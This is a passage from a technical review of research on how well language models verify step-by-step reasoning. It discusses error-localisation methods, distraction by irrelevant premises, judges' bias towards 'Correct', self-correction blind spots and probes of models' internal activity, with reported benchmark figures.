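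One of their examples is a medical question about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. The second step of the chain names a cause without support. The third and fourth steps describe immune mechanisms that fit type 1 diabetes, and nothing looks wrong until the fifth mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, not furosemide, which is a drug that makes the body shed water. The method of Fang and colleagues, which checks steps in order and stops at the first one it rejects, accepted the second step and rejected the fifth.

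Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, also looks ahead. It works in four stages:

1. For each step, a model judges whether the step follows from what came before and whether it is a proper basis for the next one.
2. If the two judgements disagree, the model breaks that part of the chain into smaller pieces and checks them again. The earliest problem that remains marks where the error becomes visible.
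3. A model reads the whole chain and proposes up to five steps where the error may have begun.
4. The model rewrites each candidate and checks whether the repair removes the inconsistency, then chooses the most likely origin.

In the diabetes example, PRO picked the second step. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, on GSM8K solutions and on medical chains, half of which contained a planted error. The error in a flawed chain counts as located only if the method names the first wrong step.

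| Method | GSM8K, valid chains passed | GSM8K, errors located | Medical, intact chains passed | Medical, errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 79% | 81% | 33% | 45% |
| PARC | 83% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Forward, step by step | 95% | 80% | 59% | 34% |
| PRO | 95% | 81% | 49% | 42% |

On GSM8K, DeepSeek located as many errors by reading the whole chain as it did with PRO. Its weakness there was false alarms on valid chains, whereas ChatGPT's was missed errors. On the medical chains, PRO located more errors than the forward check but also rejected more valid chains. Qwen2.5-32B likewise located 18% of the medical errors when it read whole chains and 40% with PRO, but the share of valid chains it accepted fell from 99% to 71%.

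Wang and colleagues also report that PRO's lead over the forward check grew with the size of the number triangle. They attribute this to the growing distance between where an error originates and where it shows. That explanation is doubtful because, if they altered the sums as Fang and colleagues did, each error shows in the same line where it originates, whatever the triangle's size.

A checker can reject a chain without knowing where the error began. Someone who notices the furosemide in the fifth step knows that the chain is flawed, whichever step introduced the error. If an error's origin is hard to find, that can explain why a checker points to the wrong step, but not why ChatGPT called so many flawed chains "Correct". Checking the whole chain even has an advantage here, because a checker that sees only the earlier steps can't use evidence that appears later.

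People can also use the graph to trace errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that finds the links between steps with PARC's method and draws them. ReasonDiag outlines in red any step that rests on a wrong premise, even if the step looks right on its own. One participant, a mathematics student, started from the outlined final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

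The 16 participants rated the tool 6.3 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though no comparison group read only the text. They rated the display of how errors spread lower, at 5.4. When one step supported many others, the lines between steps crossed so often that some participants could not tell which steps each line joined.

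## Do irrelevant premises distract the checker?

Ling and colleagues had another explanation for ChatGPT's failure. They conjectured that it was "caused by the abundance of irrelevant premises for each reasoning step". Most of what comes before a step has no bearing on whether the step is valid, and they thought this extra material misleads the model.

In the apples example that teaches the Natural Program format, the first step has four statements before it and the fifth has eight. If every earlier statement counts as a premise, the five steps have 30 premises but cite only 8. The other 22, or 73%, are irrelevant to the step in question. Whether they mislead a checker is harder to establish.

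### From solving to checking

Ling and colleagues pointed to a test from earlier in 2023 called GSM-IC, short for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context. Its designers added irrelevant information to school word problems. In the problem about Olivia's bagels, an added sentence might state how much money her brother has. The language models of the time became dramatically less accurate. Their accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers took the most common of several answers or told the model to ignore irrelevant information.

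GSM-IC measures distraction in solving problems, where a distracted model uses an irrelevant number and gets a wrong answer. A distracted checker could either miss an error or object to a valid step because of something irrelevant. ChatGPT's mistakes on whole chains were nearly all missed errors, so the conjecture that irrelevant premises distract the checker also needs to explain why distraction would lead it to accept wrong steps. One possibility is that a long text contains many numbers, so a wrong number in a step is more likely to match one of them and seem to come from the text.

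### Are newer models still distracted?

GSM-IC itself is no longer hard. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave GSM-IC's most challenging distractors to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before answering. The models' accuracy stayed high however long they reasoned.

More tempting distractors can still mislead a model. In one question that Gema and colleagues wrote, someone has a board game and a video game and wants to know how many games that makes. The prompt adds that there is a 13% probability that they are imported, and that a friend thinks the number is probably even and unlikely to exceed 38. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it did not reason first. When it reasoned at length, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 13 × 2 = 26. Over many such questions, its accuracy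 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage was typically 37 words in a problem of about 226 words. Accuracy was 58.7% without the passage and 12.3 percentage points lower with it, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

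When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the model's written reasoning about as often with the passage (85%) as without it (86%). But the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 58% to 46% when the passage was included. A checker that tested only whether each line followed from the one before could miss this kind of error, as ChatGPT missed the misreading of "pennies" in the problem about Melanie's coins.

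Akimitsu's experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra passage's content from the effect of its length. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B by adding either a tempting but irrelevant clause or a neutral description with the same length and numbers. The neutral description lowered accuracy only slightly, and the tempting clause lowered it more.

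Qu and Gomes also found that the tempting clause disrupted the stage inside the model at which it chooses which operations to perform, such as whether to subtract. When they amplified a few components that counteract the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems it had been failing. A checker that reads "20 + 12 = 34" doesn't have to choose an operation, because the step already specifies one. This weakness may therefore matter less in checking, unless the checker solves the problem again for comparison.

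Text on an unrelated subject can also lower accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a random document along with the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. Gema and colleagues, by contrast, found a drop of at most about two points from distractors on unrelated subjects. The results may not conflict, because a whole document is much longer than the few sentences Gema and colleagues inserted, and GPQA is much harder than their task of counting to two.

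The surplus premises in a chain are closer to tempting distractors, since they share the step's subject, names and numbers. *DAGGER* (2026) found that the most disruptive additions to word problems were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question. Even models specialised for reasoning lost 14 to 20 points when distractors were added. Chains also tend to accumulate surplus premises as they grow, and the number of distractors matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta got 43% of its steps right on five-step problems with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. The loss was steeper on problems that needed more steps.

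### Judging a conclusion among irrelevant rules

All these models were solving problems, but deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises is closer to checking. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems of this kind, in which the model labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. They added up to 20 rules that share terms with the real premises but don't change which conclusions follow. For example, if one premise is that every spaniel is a dog, an added rule might be that every poodle is a dog.

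| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68% | 55% |

Adding irrelevant rules lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13 points without reasoning and by 2 points with high reasoning. Even then, the rules roughly doubled its error rate, from about 2% to 4%. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model made the additional mistakes by approving bad conclusions or by rejecting good ones.

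*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen openly available models with as many as 128 irrelevant rules. The models had to follow a fixed chain of four deductions and say whether its conclusion was true. Only some of them lost accuracy, and only when there were many irrelevant rules. However, the right answer was always "True", so a model that gave that answer without reading anything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't detect the failure that Ling and colleagues were trying to explain.

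In another part of the same experiment, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted a middle link of a five-step chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without extended reasoning scored almost zero, mostly because they followed the chain to its end as if the contradiction weren't there. The prompt never told them to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so some of these errors may come from misunderstanding the label. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the good scores with irrelevant rules, which models may achieve partly because they make little use of anything outside the main chain, including statements that matter.

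### Removing the irrelevant premises

Ling and colleagues tested their conjecture by having ChatGPT check single steps, given either the full premises or only the minimal ones. With the minimal premises, they also tried the prompt with and without its worked example, the sample review with three checks.

The table adds the two-example whole-chain check for comparison and gives Youden's J in percentage points.

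| What ChatGPT judged | Worked examples | Pass rate | Detection rate | Accuracy | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | Two | 97% | 7% | 52% | 4 | 0.4 |
| One step, full premises | One | 66% | 48% | 57% | 14 | 0.4 |
| One step, minimal premises | None | 75% | 31% | 53% | 6 | 0.2 |
| One step, minimal premises | One | 85% | 54% | 69% | 39 | 1.1 |

When the prompt included the example, removing the irrelevant premises raised accuracy from 57% to 69% and J from 14 to 39. If the samples were independent, a rough 95% interval for the gain in J is 15 to 35 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Ling and colleagues took this as evidence that removing irrelevant premises is important.

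This evidence of distraction applies only to prompts with an example. When the prompt had no example and no irrelevant text, ChatGPT still scored 53%. Its J was 6, with a margin of about 7 points either way, so its verdicts may have been unrelated to validity. If irrelevant text had been the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more.

The example alone also did little. With full premises and one example, ChatGPT had a d′ of about 0.4, the same as for whole chains. J was higher, at 14 against 4, because ChatGPT approved less readily, and the same d′ gives a higher J when the threshold is less extreme. Its judgement clearly improved only when it had both the example and the shorter list of premises.

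The shorter list of premises probably helps much more when there is an example to go with it. Ling and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not run the fourth combination, full premises without an example. If the two changes had separate effects that simply add up, removing the surplus premises would raise J by 25 points with or without the example, and the missing combination would have a J of 6 − 25 = −19. ChatGPT would then approve flawed steps 19 points more often than valid ones, which is hard to believe.

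The closest substitute for the missing result is the zero-shot check of whole chains, which had a J of about 2 points. J was only about 4 points higher when ChatGPT checked single steps with minimal premises and no example, even though it was given both one step at a time and less unnecessary text. The substitute is imperfect because the whole chains weren't in the Natural Program format.

The example and the shorter list may depend on each other because the sample review includes an instruction to find a source for every number, which is easier with two or three statements to search than with ten. Or the example may simply match the task with minimal premises better, since it shows a step with three short statements before it. An example with a long list of mostly irrelevant premises might have shown ChatGPT how to handle one, but Ling and colleagues did not try this.

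### More surplus, fewer approvals

The irrelevant premises mainly made ChatGPT reject valid steps. When Ling and colleagues removed them, the average pass rate rose by 19 points and the average detection rate by only 6. ChatGPT approved 59% of all items, valid and flawed, with full premises and 65% with minimal ones. If surplus text caused approval, it should have approved more items with full premises.

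Mukherjee and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4o, which caught more errors when it was given only a step's premises but also rejected slightly more correct steps. Whether extra text makes a checker more or less lenient therefore seems to depend on the model or the prompt.

It also varied from one dataset to another. All the figures below come from the prompt with one example.

| Dataset | Pass rate, full premises | Pass rate, minimal | Detection rate, full premises | Detection rate, minimal |
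|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64% | 84% | 56% | 84% |
| AQuA | 54% | 72% | 68% | 62% |
| MATH | 58% | 70% | 56% | 76% |
| AddSub | 95% | 95% | 24% | 40% |
| Date | 26% | 90% | 76% | 56% |
| Last Letters | 96% | 96% | 5% | 6% |

On GSM8K and MATH, irrelevant premises made ChatGPT reject more correct reasoning and miss more errors, as we'd expect if they confused it. On AQuA, they made it reject more reasoning, both correct and flawed. Only AddSub resembles the original problem, since ChatGPT accepted correct reasoning at the same rate either way but missed more errors with the irrelevant premises. That difference is 8 of 50 flawed items, which could be chance.

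The date problems fit the conjecture worst. With full premises, ChatGPT rejected 74% of the valid items and 76% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts had almost no relation to validity. These problems account for the whole difference in overall approval. On the other five datasets, ChatGPT approved 66% of items with full premises and 65% with minimal ones. The extra premises there made ChatGPT worse at telling valid steps from flawed ones, but they didn't make it more lenient.

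Date chains also seem to contain few irrelevant premises. Ling and colleagues taught the format for dates with the leap-year problem, which asks for the date one week from today. The first step works out today's date from yesterday's, and its only irrelevant premise is the question. The second step also has one irrelevant premise, the statement about yesterday. One additional sentence seems unlikely to overload a model that accepted 90% of valid date items without it.

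The question itself may have distracted the checker. In the sample review, the stated purpose of the reasoning check is to find out whether the logic "correctly answers the question". A step that works out today's date doesn't answer a question about next week. If the prompt includes the question beside that step, ChatGPT may reject the step as incomplete. With minimal premises, the prompt wouldn't include the question until a later step cited it.

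This is a guess, but it fits several of the other results. The pass rate stayed at 95% on AddSub, where many problems need only one calculation, so the step does answer the question. It stayed at 96% on Last Letters, where the premises in the example contain instructions but no question. It fell on GSM8K, AQuA and MATH, where solutions usually have intermediate steps. Showing ChatGPT all the premises except the question could test the idea.

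### When removing a premise creates an error

Removing premises can also change whether a step has an error. Ling and colleagues define validity in terms of a step's full premises, but elsewhere they say a step has a grounding error if it uses information missing from the premises it cites. The rainfall step with the incomplete citation is therefore valid under their definition but still has a grounding error.

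One of their successful detections may be a case of this. ChatGPT was given a single premise, that a salesman gets one person to visit the dealership for every 25 telephone calls. The step calculated the number of visitors he needs to sell 15 cars as 15 × 2 = 30. ChatGPT rejected it because the 2 had no source. The full question presumably says that one visitor in two buys a car. If so, the step's only error is its citation, and a checker with the full premises would have good reason to accept it.

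Ling and colleagues don't say which of the two standards their annotators applied. If the annotators labelled wrong citations as flaws, the comparison was biased against showing ChatGPT all the premises, because it would have been marked down for accepting steps that did follow from everything it could see. This could explain some of the 28-point gain in detection on GSM8K, but it can't explain the rise in the pass rate, which concerns steps without such flaws.

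ChatGPT could also miss a grounding error when there were no irrelevant premises. In another example from Ling and colleagues, the only premise is the question of how many hours five people would need to paint a house. The step assumes that one person needs 240 hours and divides by five to get 48. ChatGPT noted that the 240 was not in the given information, but it accepted the step because it said the number had been calculated from another number that did have a source, though there was no such number.

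## Is the model inclined to say "Correct" whatever it reads?

ChatGPT may approve chains because of a response bias, a tendency to answer "Correct" whatever it reads, rather than because of tangled dependencies or irrelevant premises in the chain. Its verdicts on whole chains can't confirm this, because they fit both a strong bias and a poor ability to tell correct chains from incorrect ones. Other experiments changed the task, the writer of the chain or the wording of the question, and some examined the model's internals.

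### Why checking may be harder than writing

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, also had GPT-3.5 check whole solutions, and it again said "Correct" most of the time. They give three reasons why a model struggles to check even a single step:

- Checking bundles several tasks. The model has to work out what the step does, find the earlier statements it uses, and only then decide whether it is right.
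- Checking is less common than other tasks in the text that models learn from.
- The checker tends to repeat the writer's errors.

Only the last of these explanations predicts that the model will approve steps. A model that has too much to do at once, or little practice at checking, could just as well reject steps at random. But a model that takes 4² to be 8 both when it writes a step and when it checks it will approve the step because it can't tell that the step is wrong, even though this looks like leniency.

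SelfCheck, the method that Miao and colleagues propose, avoids asking whether a step is correct. It checks each step with four separate requests to the model:

1. The model states in one sentence what the step is meant to do.
2. It picks out the earlier statements that the step relies on.
3. It carries out the same task from those statements, without seeing the original step.
4. It compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

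In one example, a chain has reached the equation 6x = x² + y² and needs the area inside the curve. Its next step completes the square and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4, a circle with a radius of 3/2. The model was given only the equation and the instruction to complete the square, and it found a circle with a radius of 3. The original step is wrong, because half of 6 is 3. A bias towards approval has less chance to affect the result here, because the model worked out the step without seeing the original, though it could still favour "supports" when it compares the two versions.

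The results for the steps then give a score for the whole solution:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(contradictions + 0.3 × unrelated results))

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. This scoring is more lenient than the conjunction rule, under which a single false alarm rejects the chain.

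Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler checks on 100 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 both wrote and checked the solutions. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | 55.0% |
| Each step, with everything before it | 57.2% |
| Each step, with selected premises | 63.1% |
| Each step, with selected premises and one worked example | 64.2% |
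| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

The largest gain, about six points, came when the model was given only the premises it had selected. The prompt for that test also changed, and now listed three kinds of error to look for. Writing the step again added another 2.5 to 3.6 points, which could be due to chance with so few questions.

The averages don't show the two rates separately, but they still limit how much a change of threshold could have raised accuracy. ChatGPT's d′ on the whole chains of Ling and colleagues was about 0.4. Assuming bell curves of equal width, no threshold would give more than 58% accuracy at that d′, and an accuracy of 66.7% would need a d′ of at least 0.86. If GPT-3.5 was about as poor a judge of whole MathQA solutions, SelfCheck improved its discrimination rather than only making it stricter.

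Another experiment bears on whether checkers repeat the writer's errors. GPT-4 wrote two solutions to each of 500 GSM8K questions, and SelfCheck scores were used as weights to choose between the answers. With GPT-4 checking its own solutions, the chosen answers were right 86.9% of the time, about the same as with no check (87.1%). With the weaker GPT-3.5 as checker, they were right 88.1% of the time. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because different models make less similar mistakes. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 was the better checker, with 51.3% of the chosen answers right, compared with 48.9% for GPT-3.5.

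### Judges that accept nearly all feedback

A tendency to approve is easier to identify in a checker that has some ability to tell good from bad. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts read the feedback from six of the models and found about 5,500 valid comments and 450 invalid ones, which made incorrect suggestions or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models then judged the same comments.

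Most of these judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still be right 91% of the time, because so few comments were invalid.

The same two rates give a d′ of about 1.1, well above ChatGPT's 0.4 on whole chains, and a c of −1.2, which is a strong bias towards acceptance. This bias explains much of the model's failure to catch errors. A judge with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would catch about 70% of the invalid comments, although it would also reject about 30% of the valid ones.

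Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the typical judge but apparently no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, so its d′ is also about 1.1.

Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

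The majority vote suggests why. If each judge caught 25% of the invalid comments independently of the others, seven or more of the 14 judges would object to only about 4% of them. The actual figure was 19.2%, so the judges were largely objecting to the same comments. A veto can reject a comment when only a few judges object, but it can't catch an error that hardly any judge notices. Those errors suggest that the judges share a difficulty in telling valid comments from invalid ones, in addition to their bias toward "Correct".

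The veto helped more with estimating how good each model's feedback was. After some repair of missing verdicts, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 4.8 percentage points with a majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes. They also used labelled comments to estimate each judge's two rates and correct for them, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. That correction improves the overall estimate but doesn't show which comments are wrong.

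### Checkers that lean the other way

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers for reinforcement learning, concludes that language models used as checkers lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

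The table sets these rates beside the others. A negative c is a lean towards acceptance.

| Checker | Valid items accepted | Flawed items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on whole chains, zero-shot | 98% | 4% | 0.4 | −1.9 |
| Typical judge in Jain and colleagues | 96% | 25% | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same comments | 84% | 54% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 84% | 66% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
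| AceMath-7B-RM | 61% | 98% | 2.3 | +0.9 |

The items differ from row to row, and the wrong answers for AceMath were artificial, which may have made them easy to spot. Even so, ChatGPT has the strongest tendency to say "Correct" and is the worst at telling correct items from incorrect ones.

A tendency to say "yes" does not explain why these judges are lenient. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency, using questions about legal texts. In the neutral version, the model chose between two options, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. In other versions, it answered yes or no to "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

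In English, GPT-4o chose the first option in 2,129 of 3,394 neutral questions. When the same option became a yes-or-no question, it said "yes" only 1,249 times. The other four models also moved towards "no". The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts fit better with a shift away from the statement, by answering "no" when asked if they agree and "yes" when asked if they disagree. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree…?" accepts the first option. GPT-4o would have said "no" to that question 2,129 times if it had kept to its neutral choices, but it said it only 1,476 times. The other models also said "no" less often than their neutral choices imply. Part of the shift may come from the neutral version, where models may have favoured whichever option came first. On either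 reading, these models show no general inclination to agree.

On Last Letters, ChatGPT's tendency to favor one verdict also changed direction with the prompt. The tendency is real within a given set-up, but it isn't a fixed trait of the model.

### A model's own errors and other people's

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a checker's approval depends on which model wrote the answer, so checkers don't approve everything to the same degree. They had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge, and judge one another's answers.

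Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers when the writer was the model itself or another from the same family, such as Qwen3, but slightly fewer when the writer was from a different family. Even when the checker and writer were different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the writer's.

A uniform bias towards answering "Correct" can't produce this pattern. A bias towards familiar reasoning could, but so could differences in the errors, because each model that writes the reasoning makes its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger models' errors are harder for checkers to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct.

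Some models also check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer from Qwen3 has usually survived one round of its own checking, so the errors that remain are the ones it is least able to detect. A high acceptance rate in a second round may therefore be weak evidence of a bias toward "Correct".

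To rule out differences between errors, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply contains that statement, inserted by the researcher, and the model continues from there. The measure is:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own text / share corrected in the user's text)

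A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's text and 20% in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. These models could correct many errors in the user's text that they left uncorrected in their own replies. In models trained to reason at length, the blind spot was small or negative.

The inserted errors may make the effect look larger than it is in practice. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The experiment can't show whether the models missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it.

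This blind spot can't explain the approvals that Ling and colleagues observed. ChatGPT had written the chains, but it received them in a new request, as text from the user. Tsui found that models correct more errors when they receive text this way.

### Was approval learned in training?

Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With extended reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without the extra word and 86.8% with it. This shows that the model could already correct the error but often needed a cue to reconsider.

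Tsui traces the missing cue to training data. In five collections commonly used to train models to follow instructions, the median example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections of long reasoning written by models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics.

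These results give some support to the idea that models check poorly because they have seen few examples of checking. The support is indirect because Tsui measured whether a model corrects its own text, while Miao and colleagues were writing about judging whether a step is correct.

Training on human feedback may also teach a model to approve of what it reads. Developers commonly train models on answers that people wrote or preferred, and Tsui argues that people favour polished answers over ones with a visible mistake and a correction. But Tsui did not test the effect of human preferences, and a preference for polished answers is not the same as a preference for approval. A direct test would compare one model's pass rate and detection rate before and after it was trained on human preferences.

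The closest measurement, by Lu and colleagues, concerns a different kind of training. They compared Qwen models before and after training that mainly used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Afterwards the models were more likely to accept their own answers, whether right or wrong. But they also became better at judging answers from other model families, which a general lean towards "Correct" would not have caused.

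### Checks inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write long traces in which they check their own work. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 traces from five models into small steps and labelled how each step related to earlier ones. In a local check, the model reviews a step it has just written, while in a global check it reviews the whole solution after reaching an answer. Local checks were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace against 6.1.

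Lee and colleagues found that local checks often helped. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were right, as judged by a language model. This means that models often "corrected" steps that were already right. The corrected steps led to a right final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

The remarks that models made along the way also distinguished right steps from wrong ones to some degree. Steps that received a positive remark, such as "looks good", were right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% after an expression of uncertainty and 45.6% after a negative remark.

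Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies that found global checks mostly restate the answer, right or wrong. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *First Try Matters*. They took 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and compared each answer the model reached in a trace with the next. In over 90% of cases, the later reasoning left the answer unchanged or replaced one right answer with another. For most models, it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time.

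Most of that agreement may be justified, because a check should confirm a first answer that is right. The 90% therefore doesn't measure bias. A better measure is how many wrong first answers the later checks correct. Final accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than first-answer accuracy. For a model whose first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean that the checks corrected about one wrong answer in seven, after subtracting any right answers they made wrong. That is a poor rate of detection given that the checks took up between 17% and 48% of the text.

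Local and global checks differ in much the same way as checks of single steps and whole chains. But the errors left for a global check are different, because it comes after local checks that have already removed some of the mistakes the model can recognise.

Practice at global checking did not seem to teach models to correct themselves either. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces that ended at the first answer and on traces with up to five more rounds of checking. The longer traces raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the later checks for only 0.3.

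### What a model's activations contain

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's internal activity contained signs of correctness that its verdicts didn't reflect. Other researchers have looked for such signs with a probe, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether the reasoning is right.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine models' activity at the end of a solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.95 on new problems, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a scale of 1 to 5, the stated confidence averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones.

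Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but express confidence in them anyway. The probe may instead mostly recognise hard problems, on which any solution is likely to be wrong. They tested this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones still got higher error scores, but the gap for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.55 standard deviations, an AUC of only about 0.65. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was 0.13 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.54.

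Difficulty would also explain why the probe was poor at choosing among solutions. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, at least one was right 88% of the time. The solution the probe scored highest was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random one and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUC of 0.95 should have done much better.

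The labels covered only final answers, so a chain that reached the right answer by luck counted as right, and these probes show nothing about individual steps. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's activity changes more erratically from layer to layer when it writes a factually wrong step than when it writes a correct one, even when the steps are equally complex. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that activity partway through a stretch of reasoning predicts whether the next intermediate answer will be right. Both studies examined models as they wrote, and the same information may not be available to a model when it reads a chain and judges it.

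Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied the verdicts of four small models. The models read a solution to a word problem with one addition, then completed a statement about whether the solution was valid. The solution could contain an error in one place, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", or the same error in both the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

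Three of the four models usually told the flawed solution from a correct one when the two numbers disagreed, but all four did badly when the wrong number appeared twice. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both solutions correctly in only 12% of pairs, mostly because it called the flawed one valid. Yet all four gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to the order of operations inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers. A few components in the middle layers checked whether the two numbers matched, but the correct sum appeared only in later layers, too late for that check. When the researchers copied activity from a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B into an early one, its accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

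These models objected when the numbers disagreed, so they did not approve everything they read. They approved errors that were consistent with the rest of the solution. Accumulation errors make many flawed chains consistent in this way, so a checker that only compares the numbers will find that they match.

It is unknown whether ChatGPT failed in this way. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied much smaller models on sums of two single-digit numbers, and those models had to give a verdict at once, whereas ChatGPT could write out its checks first. Researchers could make the same comparison without access to a model's activity by giving it flawed chains in which the wrong number carries through to the end, and copies in which the later steps use the right number. A checker generally inclined to say "Correct" would accept both, while one that relies on consistency would reject mainly the copies.

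## Do stronger models still miss errors when they read a whole proof?

Stronger models catch far more errors than ChatGPT did in 2023, when it approved nearly every chain of reasoning. On hard proofs, though, some of the best models of 2026 still accept more than half of the flawed ones.

In 2024, models were already worse at finding errors in solutions to harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models find the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Each model's score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct solutions, which is low if either accuracy is low. GPT-4o's score fell from 79 on school problems to 54 on the hardest competition problems, while the score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell only from 93 to 82.

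### Proofs by frontier models

The solutions in ProcessBench came from openly available models of modest strength. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It keeps 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Experts, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the steps.

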